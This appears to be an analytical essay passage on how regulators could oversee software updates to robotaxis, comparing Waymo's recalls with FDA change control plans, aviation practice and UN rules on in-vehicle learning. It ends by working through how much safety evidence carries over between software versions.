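American manufacturers can update a car's software quickly because they do not need federal approval for each change. Waymo completed its school-bus repair 18 days after deciding on it, and its cars would have gone on passing school buses for longer if the update had needed approval. But the recall procedure requires a manufacturer only to describe the remedy, not to prove that it works. In its notice on the flooded-road recall, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy but did not mention test results.

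In 2022, the US Congress allowed manufacturers to have planned changes to a medical device authorised in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the company will collect data, retrain and test, and it includes an assessment of what could go wrong. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

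Suppose a company sells software that detects eye disease in photographs and wants to support a new camera. Its plan could specify how many patients it will photograph with the new camera and require the retrained model to meet the same two goals that IDx-DR had to meet in its trial. The plan should also require the model to meet those goals on photographs from the old camera, because retraining could make the software worse at reading those. If the model misses either goal on either camera's photographs, the company can't release it under the plan.

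This works well for a narrow task with common cases and clear pass marks. The parts of a driving system can affect each other in many more ways. A plan to improve predictions of other road users would probably have included tests of those predictions, and Waymo's August release might have passed them all. The plan would have prevented the school-bus fault only if someone had traced the predictions to the feature for priority vehicles and required a test with a bus.

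Aviation developers freeze the model, so the aircraft flies with exactly the version they verified. Engineers can retrain it on the ground, but the result counts as a design change, so they have to analyse its effects and repeat the affected verification. The aviation authority, or for smaller changes an organisation it has authorised, then approves the new version. This process suits equipment used in a fairly stable environment with a trained pilot on board. On city streets, a frozen detector that missed a new type of vehicle would keep missing it until a retrained version was approved.

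These methods can be combined. A restriction, such as keeping the cars off freeways, rarely makes them more dangerous, so a company should be free to impose one within hours. Lifting it exposes people to the hazard again, so that should require more evidence. In June Waymo decided for itself when its cars could return to the freeway, but in California the state now makes that decision, and it should ask for the tests that the June filing left out.

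### Learning inside the vehicle

In all the updates described so far, the company trains a new version centrally and sends it to the fleet. A car could also adjust its own parameters as it drives, which is known as online or in-vehicle learning. Each car would then gradually become a different system. A car that mostly drove in dry suburbs might get worse at driving in city rain, and tests on one car would no longer be good evidence about the others.

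Accounts of the new UN rules differ on whether they forbid learning in the vehicle after approval. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), a law firm's summary, gives both versions. The heading is "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but the sentence below it states that the framework assumes the software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time. The closing advice is that systems "cannot rely on" such learning.

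The difference matters legally because a prohibition would require an authority to refuse a car that learns as it drives. If there is only an assumption, the rules were not written for such a car, and the authority would have to decide whether their tests and audits meant anything for it. The sentence about an assumption is more specific, so it is probably the better guide, but it is still a paraphrase, and a manufacturer would need the regulation's exact wording.

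In practice the result under type approval may be much the same. An older UN rule, Regulation 156, requires manufacturers to track which software each vehicle has and to assess whether an update affects its approval. A car that rewrote its driving policy every day could hardly meet those requirements. It is less clear how the rule applies to smaller adjustments. A car that recalibrates its confidence in its predictions while driving changes only one or two numbers, but these numbers can affect when it brakes.

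Under either reading, a company can still collect data with its cars, retrain centrally and release a new version, which is how robotaxi fleets mostly learn.

### How much evidence may carry over

On the strictest view, any change produces a new system whose record starts at zero. No company could then show that its cars cause fewer deaths, because it would replace each version long before driving the hundreds of millions of miles required. Waymo takes nearly the opposite approach and pools the miles from all versions.

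Most safety engineers would take a position in between, based on what the change could affect. Nouri and colleagues stress traceability for this reason. If engineers can trace each requirement to the parts that fulfil it, they can work out which tests to repeat after a change. Installing a new pedestrian detector doesn't affect the strength of the brakes, so the brake measurements still hold, but the miss rates must be measured again. This approach works for a modular car with separate learned parts. If one large network does everything from camera image to steering, retraining it could affect any of its behaviour, and engineers could rely on little of the earlier evidence about its driving.

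A simple bound shows how much an old record can contribute. Let $c$ be the confidence that the old version met its safety target, and $\varphi$ the confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. The confidence that the new version meets the target is then at least

$$c + \varphi - 1$$

With 95% confidence in the old version and 90% in the comparison, this gives a lower bound of 85%. Even if the old version's safety were certain, the bound would be only 90%, so more miles on the old software can't make up for weak regression tests. The doubts also add up over successive updates. Ten updates, each with 99% confidence that it made nothing worse, would lower the bound from 95% to 85%, unless new driving evidence restored some of the confidence.

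Pooling crash data across software releases can hide a bad update. Suppose Waymo's next release doubled the rate of injury crashes and its cars drove 10 million miles before anybody noticed. They would have about 13 such crashes instead of 7. Adding those crashes and miles to the 271 million miles already recorded would raise the overall rate from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and Waymo would still report an 82% reduction compared with human drivers. An analyst who looked at the new release separately would have good reason for alarm, because 13 or more crashes would happen by chance only about one time in 50 if the rate had not changed.

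Waymo's objection that splitting its crash record by software release leaves too few crashes to analyse is weaker now that its California fleet drives 10 million miles in about four weeks. The company could publish injury crashes for each release and show whether any release was much worse than the one before. It could not detect a release that was 20% worse from these figures, because that would mean about eight crashes instead of seven. To detect changes that small, or changes in deaths, the company still has to rely on its regression tests, which neither of its two recall filings describes.
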